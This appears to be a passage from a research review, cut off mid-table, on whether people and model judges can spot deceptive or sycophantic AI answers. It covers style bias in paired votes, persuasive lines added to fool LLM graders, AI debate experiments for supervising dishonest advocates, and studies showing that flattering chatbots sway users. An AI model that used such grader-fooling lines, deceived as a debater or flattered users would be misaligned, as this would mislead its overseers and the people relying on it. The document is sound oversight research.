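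These effects are modest. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%, and 16.8% higher odds means 53.9%. But small advantages can add up over thousands of votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features together, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places, and one that used a lot of formatting fell 48 places.

The association with bold text was much weaker when people had exchanged several messages with the models before voting, while the association with vocabulary barely changed. Bold text may mostly sway people who take only a quick look. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

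*RSI Arena* (2026) reports a much larger raw effect, with the longer answer winning 72% of 999 decisive votes. Part of this is probably because the models that wrote longer answers may also have written better ones. Controlling for style narrowed the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of ten models from 365 points to 208. On the usual rating scale, that lowers the top model's expected win rate against the bottom one from 89% to 77%. In this analysis, lists and bold text had larger effects than length.

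Because all three sets of votes answer a preference question, they are better evidence that style influences choices than that it conceals deception.

### People rating and comparing the same answers

Evidence that style affects paired votes doesn't show whether it would have affected separate ratings less. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgement on the same answers. In one format, people rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7. In the other, they chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The verdict implied by the ratings differed from the paired choice for 58% of 500 pairs.

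Much of that disagreement is probably noise. When four people compared the same pairs, the fourth agreed with the other three only 62.7% of the time, even though it counted as half an agreement when just one side called a tie. Two rounds of comparisons would therefore also have disagreed fairly often. Rating scales also produce ties, which people may break when they compare the answers directly.

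Bansal and colleagues describe a case in which people rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one in a side-by-side comparison. This counts against the idea that people always favour polish in pairs. Across the whole dataset, the answers people preferred in pairs were not longer than the rejected ones and did not have more unique words. However, one model wrote all the answers under a length limit, so they probably varied less in style than answers from competing chatbots do.

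*JudgmentBench* (2026) offers stronger evidence in favour of comparison. It had people either compare answers prepared at known levels of quality, such as "good" and "excellent", or score them against a rubric. The better answer came out ahead 66.9% of the time in comparisons and 54.2% of the time with rubric scores. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring. People can evidently use a second answer to recognise real differences in quality, at least when the worse answer has not been made to look better than it is.

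### Model judges swayed by style

Researchers have tested the effects of answer style more thoroughly on language models acting as judges than on people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four models judge pairs of answers from the MT-Bench conversations. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic without changing its facts, and the judges compared the pair again. They changed their verdict in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

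The three kinds of rewriting had almost identical effects. However, for the sycophantic version, the model was instructed to be polite, supportive and open to other perspectives. It was not instructed to agree with the user's beliefs, so the result is weak evidence about flattery of a rater's own views.

These conversations have no answer key, so an overturned verdict may have been wrong in the first place. Some close calls might also have flipped after a neutral rewrite. A second test avoids these problems. Tripathi and colleagues used prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When two answers followed all the rules but differed in style, the judges gave them identical scores in 85–93% of cases. In direct comparisons, the same judges called a tie, the correct verdict, in only 2–7%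 of cases.

This resembles the main study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people gave responses similar ratings but ranked them quite differently. The rankings in that study may have reflected a real difference that didn't show up in the ratings, but the paired preferences here were spurious because the answers were equally good by the stated standard.

Separate scores were stable, but they were still sensitive enough to distinguish the answers when one broke some of the rules. Two of the larger models usually recognised the better answer in both formats until the researchers made the worse one more assertive. Their accuracy then fell sharply in pairs, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two of its three rules, but barely changed with separate scores. The judges could have checked every rule by reading the answers, so style can distract a judge even from something it can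 verify.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added lines such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly" to solutions to maths problems. When 14 models scored incorrect solutions one at a time, such lines led every model to score some of them higher. In a paired test, one model compared two solutions to each of 100 problems. Without persuasive lines, the first set of solutions won 36% of the time, lost 41% and tied 23%. Five of the six persuasion techniques with reported results raised its win rate to between 40.5% and 42%, and the sixth, an appeal to pity, barely changed it.

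Most of the extra wins came from ties. With the most effective technique, which claimed that the judge had approved similar reasoning before, wins rose by six points, ties fell by 5.5 and losses fell by half a point. Persuasion seems to have swayed the judge more often when the two answers were close than when one was clearly better. But the test used only 100 problems and one judge, so shifts this small could partly be due to chance. Hwang and colleagues show that persuasive lines may still work in paired judgements, but not that they work better there than in single judgements.

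*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question for recorded speech. It tested six AI judges of speech quality, five of which could compare two clips. When two clips were identical except that one was six decibels louder, all five favoured the louder one, with an average preference of 0.578 (where 0.5 means no preference). Scores for single clips did not consistently rise with loudness. In another test, one judge gave a clip nearly the same score with or without a second of silence at each end, but when it compared the two versions, it strongly favoured the one without silence (its preference for the padded clip was 0.069).

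Comparing pairs therefore revealed small differences that scores had missed, but it also let irrelevant differences affect the judgements. The judges' explanations did little to show which kind of difference had influenced a decision. Explanations from one judge whose decisions changed with loudness never used words such as "loud" or "quiet", and mostly referred to general qualities such as naturalness.

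### Do people behave like these models?

Huo and colleagues also played 60 of the pairs to 15 listeners, a small but direct comparison with the judges. People favoured the louder clip slightly more than the judges did (0.612 against 0.578), although loudness is no better a sign of quality for people than for machines. People only weakly preferred a wordier sentence with the same meaning (0.547), which may have been chance, while the judges strongly preferred it (0.707). People tended to prefer a neutral voice to a happy one, while the judges on average slightly preferred the happy one.

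Results from model judges may therefore apply to people for some cues but not others, and this is likely true for text as well. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared human votes from Chatbot Arena with the verdicts of seven models and found that all seven gave length a significantly different weight than people did. So although a wordy rewrite changes a model's verdict in a third of pairs, that figure is a poor estimate of how often it would change a person's.

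There is better reason to expect confident wording to affect people, since Hosking and colleagues found that it had a large effect on human crowdworkers. Those crowdworkers scored each answer separately, so scoring answers one at a time does not protect people the way it seems to protect models. It is still unclear whether making people choose between two answers would strengthen the effect or whether the contrast would help them discount the confident wording.

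To test whether side-by-side comparison changes the influence of style, people would need to judge the same rewritten answers both alone and in pairs, on questions with known correct answers. Bansal and colleagues compared the two formats but did not manipulate style. Hosking and colleagues did manipulate style, but without comparing the formats. *JudgmentBench* comes closest, but it varied quality and did not make the worse answers more appealing. In a new experiment, the honest answer would need to be the more confident one in half of the pairs. If raters did well on those pairs and badly on the others, they would be following tone, even if their overall accuracy was close to 50%.

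The results from people and models are compatible if comparison magnifies whichever difference raters respond to, as the forced-choice model predicts. That difference was mostly quality in *JudgmentBench* and mostly style in the tests by Tripathi and colleagues. A deceptive answer may differ from an honest one in both quality and style, and nobody has measured which difference matters more to people.

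### Matching answers and adjusting the votes

Evaluators can try to remove the influence of style before the judgement, by rewriting both answers to have the same tone, length and formatting, or afterwards, with statistics.

The statistical method usually extends the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into a strength for each model that wrote answers. Zilinskas and colleagues used a version that, with one style feature, amounts to

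P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γΔ)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and Δ is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B. The votes determine γ, the weight that voters appear to give the feature. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and a total of 0 gives 50%. Ranking the models by β alone estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same style.

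*AlpacaEval* is an automatic test in which a model judges pairs of answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Those votes are also related to length, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the adjusted judge is better at recognising correct answers.

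Adjustment removes only the average effect of measured features. The Compar:IA analysis covered bold text and sentence length but did not measure how confident an answer sounds. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and five levels of positive or negative sentiment to the earlier controls for Chatbot Arena, but the expanded controls still omit many ways of sounding trustworthy. Weights from one site may also not apply to another, since length mattered most in one analysis and formatting mattered more in others.

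Adjusting for style can also remove real differences in quality. If longer answers win because they are more complete, controlling for length penalises completeness. Arena notes that positive sentiment may also be related to how good an answer is. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with other benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjustment made the rankings a better measure of capability. They recommend publishing both adjusted and unadjusted rankings, which at least shows readers how much a ranking depends on style.

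Adjusting a ranking doesn't correct the verdict on any particular pair, so a rater who missed a deception because the wrong answer sounded confident still doesn't know it was wrong. If the deceptive answer is always the more confident one, statistics can't separate the effects of confidence and deceptiveness, so the experimenter has to vary the two independently before anyone judges the answers.

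Matching the answers in advance avoids that problem and keeps tone from pushing raters' accuracy below chance. It may also make any remaining difference in content easier to notice, because the random errors in the rater's two impressions are more alike. But a rater who knows nothing about the research on the supplement may just guess between two equally confident answers.

Some differences in style are also part of what makes an answer honest. The honest answer about the supplement sounds hesitant because the evidence is weak, and it is longer because it mentions the fourth trial. Making it as confident as the deceptive answer would overstate the evidence, and cutting it to the same length might remove the trial. Adding caveats to the deceptive answer would make it less deceptive. Evaluators can safely match formatting and forceful phrasing, but they have to keep any uncertainty that the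 evidence requires, and a persuasive deceptive answer will still have the advantage of leaving it out.

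## Honest and dishonest AI advocates before a human judge

In the pairs discussed so far, neither answer was written in reply to the other. The honest answer about the anxiety supplement could mention the large trial, but it couldn't point out that the other answer left it out. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers to the same question, and each reads what the other has written and can respond to it. A judge who knows less than either advocate then decides which answer is right.

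Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. In that case, advocates who make false claims will usually lose, and an AI system trained to win debates will learn not to make them.

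Debate gives the judge more information than other forms of side-by-side comparison because the judge doesn't have to find the weak point alone. An honest advocate who knows about the large trial can tell the judge what the other answer leaves out. The dishonest advocate then has to concede the point, ignore it or attack it, for example by claiming that the trial used too low a dose.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single advocate who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge knows both possible answers and can usually question the advocate, but hears no opposing argument. Consultancy is therefore similar to judging answers one at a time when half are honest and half are deceptive, which makes it a fair baseline for mixed pairs.

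In both formats, judges say which answer is right, not who is being deceptive. In a debate, judges who choose an answer also show which advocate they think is deceptive, because they know that exactly one advocate is defending a wrong answer.

### Arguments about a story the judges could read

The earliest of these experiments with human judges found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, from QuALITY, a collection of difficult reading questions. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and wrote short arguments, some for the correct answer to a question and some for a tempting wrong one, each with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer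 was wrong.

The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could read the whole story. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges answered 68.0% of these correctly with only the story, 73.3% when they also had the quotations for both answers, and 71.7% when they had the quotations and the arguments. The order was the same for the other questions, so the quotations helped but adding the arguments did not.

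Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped paying attention to them after finding them misleading. This protects a judge from the dishonest argument but also prevents the honest one from helping.

The writers for each side had argued independently, so neither could expose the other's mistakes. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired ten writers to add counter-arguments. One question asked what an alien ship was mainly concerned about. The correct answer was delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them to bounty hunters. The argument for the correct answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The counter-argument called that argument deceptive because it hid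 the masters' bad intentions. Since a dishonest advocate can also accuse the other side of omissions, the judge has to work out which accusations are fair.

Sixteen judges, chosen as the best of 32, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, they chose the right answer 72.2% of the time and the wrong one 20.7% of the time. With only the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. When Parrish and colleagues increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, with or without the arguments. The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

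With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. More importantly, judges in both experiments could consult the story and already answered correctly about three-quarters of the time with the quotations alone, so advocates had less to offer than they would if the judges couldn't read the source.

### Judges who had to rely on the advocates

Michael and colleagues also used QuALITY stories but hid them from the judges. Judges saw only what the advocates wrote and the short passages they quoted, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as both advocates and judges. A judge could end a session at any point and lost a few points for each extra round.

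Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

The p-value is probably too small, because the test assumes that sessions were independent, although the same few people judged many of them. The consultancies started months after the debates, but this is unlikely to explain why debate did better. Judges learned the correct answer after every session, so their extra experience probably favoured consultancy.

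When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in consultancies, where they were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches the model in a bad lie can confidently reject its answer, whereas a judge who catches none can never be sure that the model is honest. In debates, GPT-4 often repeated its quotations, and judges rated it much worse than people at responding to its opponent.

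AI advocates did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The advocates were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the version that a model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one people judged 47 questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people with no help. In earlier research, people who had the full story scored 89% on similar questions. Transcripts had the same 900-word limit in both formats, so debate's advantage did not come from giving judges more to read.

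Michael and colleagues thought their AI debates had failed because GPT-4 was a weak advocate. That can't be the whole explanation, because Khan and colleagues first tried GPT-4 without selecting the most persuasive arguments, and judges were still right in at least 86% of debates. Differences in the instructions, the questions or the judges must have mattered as well.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive advocates make debates less reliable. With language models as judges, verdicts became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies as the advocates became more persuasive. In debates, greater skill helped the advocate for the correct answer more than the opponent, but in consultancies it mostly made wrong answers more convincing. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated, though this experiment used different questions.

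When the two sides are equally skilled, this is good evidence against the fear that the more persuasive answer wins, but it doesn't cover a smooth deceptive answer next to an awkward honest one. Training also discourages current chatbots from lying, and Khan and colleagues found that models defending a wrong answer often conceded. A system that had learned to deceive would presumably concede less.

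### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a topic on which people already have opinions, unlike a science-fiction story they haven't read. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim, which someone who believes in masks could easily get wrong, was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking bacteria and viruses.

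Judges gave an initial verdict, then heard from either one GPT-4o advocate (a consultancy) or two (a debate). The advocates cited sources, and judges could ask questions. Each session had three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancies.

Debate's final lead was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, and only the larger lead was statistically significant. A direct test of the difference between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so this does not show that debate works less well for sceptics.

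The second advocate seems to have helped people with mainstream views mainly by protecting verdicts that were already right. From the figures that Rahman and colleagues report, these judges corrected about as many of their wrong initial verdicts after a debate (43%) as after a consultancy (42%). But they abandoned only 13% of their right verdicts after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. The contradictory passages in the experiment by Lee and colleagues made people warier of right and wrong answers alike, whereas debate made these judges warier only about abandoning right verdicts.

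A judge can also start with an opinion about the AI system itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a shorter version of the same research, published at the AI conference AAAI, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. All could chat freely with GPT-3.5, and half first read model-written arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The model's own answers were right for three of each person's four questions, or 75%, so people would have done at least as well by accepting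 them.

The arguments did make people less inclined to follow the model, and those who read them were more accurate when its answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, but Si and colleagues also found that seeing both sides made people less likely to be misled by wrong answers. However, participants who read both arguments were slightly worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

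In the main experiment, 106 people received long answers from GPT-4 and could research the questions online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its claims. This guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Nobody argued for the opposite answer, so the result is not evidence against debate. It does suggest that people who trust a system may keep trusting it even when they can look things up.

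Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered wrongly (4.52 against 5.60 on average), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This would raise their scores even if they couldn't notice the model's mistakes, but it would stop working once the model knew more than they did about everything. The message counts are only suggestive evidence of this, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations anyway.

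Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate and consultancy across many tasks, with weaker language models as judges. They also tested "open consultancy", in which the advocate argues for whichever answer it chooses. According to Recchia and colleagues, both research teams found open consultancy hard to beat reliably.

### How much the format explains

The forced-choice formula predicts that judges will do better in debates than in consultancies even if neither advocate responds to the other. The table compares the formula's predictions, based on judges' accuracy in consultancies, with the actual results.

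| Material and advocates | Consultancy | Predicted for debate | Actual debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human advocates | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Stories, GPT-4 | 80% | 89% | 78% |
| Stories, GPT-4-Turbo selected for persuasiveness | 78% | at least 86% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 60% | 68% | 70% |

The calculation uses separate accuracy figures for honest and dishonest consultants where possible, to remove the effect of judges' general trust in consultants. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one, which gives a d′ of 0.67. For the human advocates, the prediction assumes that half of the consultants were honest. Khan and colleagues give only an overall figure in their text, so the prediction based on it is a minimum.

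Three of the four debate scores are close to the prediction, so judges could have done about as well by forming a separate impression of each advocate and choosing the more convincing one. Debate's lead over consultancy is real and useful, but it isn't evidence that rebuttals exposed anything.

The calculation also doesn't show that rebuttals were useless. In both experiments with stories, each debater had half as much space per round as a consultant. If shorter arguments are harder to judge, something else in the debates, possibly the rebuttals, must have offset that disadvantage.

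The formula also assumes that the two impressions are independent, which is doubtful for the COVID-19 claims. A judge who already thinks a claim is true will find the advocate for it more convincing and the opponent less so, so comparing the two cancels less of the judge's error. In the extreme case, the prediction falls from 68% to 63%, which would leave about seven points attributable to the debate itself.

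Debates between copies of GPT-4 did much worse than predicted. GPT-4's lies were easy to catch in a consultancy, where the judge could concentrate on one advocate. In a debate, catching them was partly up to the honest copy, which did it badly.

### Quotations, rebuttals and extra time

No single experiment separates the effects of the different parts of a debate, but together the experiments give some idea of which parts matter. Both the single-turn experiment and the preliminary one by Recchia and colleagues tested showing people arguments for both answers without rebuttals, and neither found an overall gain. However, they compared two arguments with none, so they don't measure what a second argument adds to the first. Si and colleagues made that comparison, but removing truth bias could explain their small gain.

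Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate and included a "double consultancy," in which two advocates argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. Recchia and colleagues report that this was the strongest of the baselines they tried. One would expect this result if much of the benefit comes simply from hearing both sides.

The evidence that rebuttals help judges is weak. In the two-turn experiment, judges who had read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before seeing the counter-arguments and 72.2% afterwards. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, and their debaters wrote the first round without seeing each other's arguments.

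Among the debates that judges got wrong, the honest advocate had failed to respond properly to the opponent in 26% in the study by Khan and colleagues and 21% in the study by Michael and colleagues. These figures don't show whether rebuttals affect verdicts, because both teams looked for this fault only in debates with a wrong verdict. Honest advocates may have been just as unresponsive in the debates they won.

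There is better evidence that verified quotations help judges. They raised human judges' accuracy by about five points on the largest set of questions in the single-turn experiment. Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 judges, and 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers also removed parts of the debates, though only with model judges. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with arguments and quotations, and highest with quotations alone. The advocates' own arguments seem to have helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

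However, more quotation is not always better. Human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges were wrong more often. Software can confirm that a passage is genuine but not that it is representative. Khan and colleagues report that in 74% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Often the consultant had quoted passages that seemed to support that answer and avoided the ones that refuted it.

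The supplement example shows why it matters who chooses the quotations. If the deceptive advocate quotes the three small trials, a verification tool will confirm that the quotations are accurate, and the judge will have more reason to believe a misleading answer. If the honest advocate then quotes the large trial, the same tool will confirm to the judge that the trial wasn't made up.

Extra time seems to matter less. In pilot tests for the single-turn experiment, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference to judges who had the arguments. Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or just read a finished transcript. Stopping too soon can still lead to mistakes. Michael and colleagues found that a quarter of the wrong verdicts in human debates came from judges who had ended the debate after one round, before either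 side could answer the other.

A debate also depends on the honest advocate's knowledge and skill. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest advocate had chosen poor quotations, which was the most common problem Khan and colleagues found. These advocates had access to the whole story and knew which answer to defend. An advocate for the honest answer about the supplement would first have to find the large trial, and if both advocates are copies of a model that has no information about it, neither will tell the judge about it.

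## Flattering answers and the people they flatter

Most judges in those debates had nothing personal at stake. Someone who asks a chatbot about a supplement she takes, or about a quarrel with a friend, usually hopes for a particular answer. If she compares a sycophantic answer with an honest one, she is choosing between the answer she hoped for and one she may not like.

A sycophantic answer changes to suit the user, so it can look sound until one sees the answer the same model gives someone with the opposite view. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot will probably say yes to someone who asks whether movies are getting longer, and also to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Users can look up film lengths, but no similar record can settle whether a user was right to cancel on a friend.

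### People who were told they were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often than people did. For general requests for advice, the gap was 48%, which seems to be in percentage points because Cheng and colleagues describe it as the difference from a human rate of 39%. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

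They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four such disputes and read a reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight turns. Each participant received either only approval or only disapproval of their behaviour. The table gives the effect of approval in points on a seven-point scale.

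| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
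| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the stated source, approval had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. But people who had already accepted the verdict had a reason to call the adviser objective, so this may not mean that a reputation for objectivity makes flattery more effective.

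Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues trusted the same reply less and rated it lower when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person. But approving replies changed their views of the dispute about as much in both cases, so a rater can give an answer a lower score and still be persuaded by it.

The experiments compare approval with disapproval, which is not quite the same as comparing flattery with honesty. In the imagined disputes, the disapproving reply matched the Reddit consensus. But in the live chats, the model had only the participant's account, and some participants may have been in the right, so some of the lower ratings for disapproving models could be fair. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

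Cheng and colleagues note in a 2025 preprint that this kind of sycophancy is hard for users and developers to assess in a single exchange, since personal questions have no agreed answer to check against. They avoided this problem by testing models on posts from 2,000 people whom others had found to be in the wrong. One approving response proves little, but a model that sides with 51% of these posters is clearly too generous.

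### Which chatbot looks biased

Political questions test more directly whether people can tell when a chatbot is pandering to them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased, and they preferred and chose to interact with the sycophantic ones. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeing one had the opposite effect. The paper is a preprint and may not yet have been peer reviewed.

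In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the participant's view, told it to question that view, or gave it no instruction, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, which also used Claude and Gemini, separated chatbots that gave facts from those that only validated or disagreed.

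When the two were separated, one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, while validation accounted for the effect on enjoyment. If the same holds for the anxiety supplement, readers would enjoy the answer because it praises them for trusting their instincts, but they would be persuaded mostly by its selective list of trials. A rater who looks out for praise would therefore be checking for the less harmful part of the answer.

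People were partly right to call the disagreeing chatbots biased, since the researchers had instructed these chatbots to challenge them. A chatbot that always argues against the user is no more balanced than one that always agrees. The clearer mistake was to see the agreeing chatbot as unbiased, even though people had stated their own opinion just before the conversation and could compare the replies with it.

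Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied praise and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. Two versions adapted to the user, telling people who liked the cars only about the benefits and people who didn't only about the risks. The other two gave both sides throughout. One version of each kind complimented the user, and the other kept to a neutral, professional tone.

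Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, for example whether it was "pretending something just to please its users". On a scale where 7 is the most authentic, the results were:

| | Compliments | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the user's view | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Gave both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that agreed seemed less authentic than the balanced one when compliments were present, but more authentic when they were absent. This reversal is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but judging by the reported standard errors, neither difference is reliable on its own. The finding that agreement without compliments seems more authentic than balance therefore needs to be replicated.

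Participants' comments fit the same pattern. Among those whose chatbot agreed with them and complimented them, 26 were sceptical of it, nearly half of the group if the four groups were equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man". A participant whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone noticed the agreement but attributed it to the good points he had made.

A University of Florida summary, *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), goes further and states that the chatbot's shifting opinions were much less noticeable without compliments. Sun and Wang's results don't quite show that, because judging a chatbot's authenticity is different from noticing that its opinions shift. They did ask participants whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, but they report the answers only by stance, combining both tones. The chatbots that adapted scored 4.58 out of 7 and the balanced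 ones 4.01, so people noticed little even with compliments included, and many seem to have thought the balanced chatbot was adapting too.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence that tone matters. When the adviser used a neutral style, its approval raised people's trust in its integrity by 0.61 points, but a warm, human-like style reduced that gain by 0.57 points, to almost nothing. The warm style did not significantly reduce the effect of approval on people's views of the dispute. Obvious friendliness may make people suspicious of a flatterer without making them doubt what it told them.

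### When the honest answer looks like the biased one

Each participant used only one kind of chatbot, so the experiments can only suggest what would happen if a user saw an honest answer and a flattering one together. The honest answer might well look biased to her because it differs from what she believes, and the flattering answer next to it presents her belief as the sensible starting point.

Cheng and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how strong this could be. The confidence intervals from the live chats imply that approval raised ratings of quality, trust and willingness to return by about 0.3 standard deviations each. If a user saw both answers and picked the one she trusted more, the forced-choice formula predicts she would pick the flattering one 58% of the time. If she had to identify the dishonest answer and went by trust alone, she would be right only 42% of the time. This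 matches the d′ of −0.30 used earlier as a hypothetical case. The effect size now comes from data, but applying it to pairs is still a guess.

She may also read the two answers with unequal care. Sun and Wang measured resistance to the chatbot by asking participants whether they felt irritated and whether they had looked for flaws in the responses. Resistance was higher for the balanced chatbots (2.75) than for the ones that agreed (2.09). If the same happened when she compared two answers, she would check the honest one more closely, and any small awkwardness in it, such as a clumsy caveat about the large trial, would be more likely to count against it.

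Comparison could also make flattery easier to notice. "You were right to trust your instincts" may look like an attempt to please when it appears beside a plain account of four trials. In Sun and Wang's experiment, participants who met open flattery were often suspicious of it even without a comparison, and asking them to detect it would presumably make them more suspicious. Quiet, selective agreement is harder to detect because it contains no open flattery for a user to find.

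Asking users which answer they prefer gives the flattering one a further advantage, since they can prefer it for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, based on five studies with 3,075 people, that sycophantic AI immediately gives users emotional support and esteem support, meaning reassurance of their worth. Someone anxious enough to take a supplement may want that support.

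### What people choose in paired votes

Real paired votes show a preference for agreement, but a smaller one than these experiments might suggest. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences also chose convincingly written sycophantic responses over correct ones a "non-negligible fraction of the time", which suggests a real problem but does not mean that people usually prefer the sycophantic answer.

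Users are often right, so matching their views is not always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated answers to valid claims from answers to invalid or doubtful ones. They used three sets of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on responses. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses as if they had written the request themselves. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, which the researchers split into pairs. The researchers used a language model to score how far each response validated the user's claim.

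| Dataset | Preferred response validated more | Equal | Preferred response validated less | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

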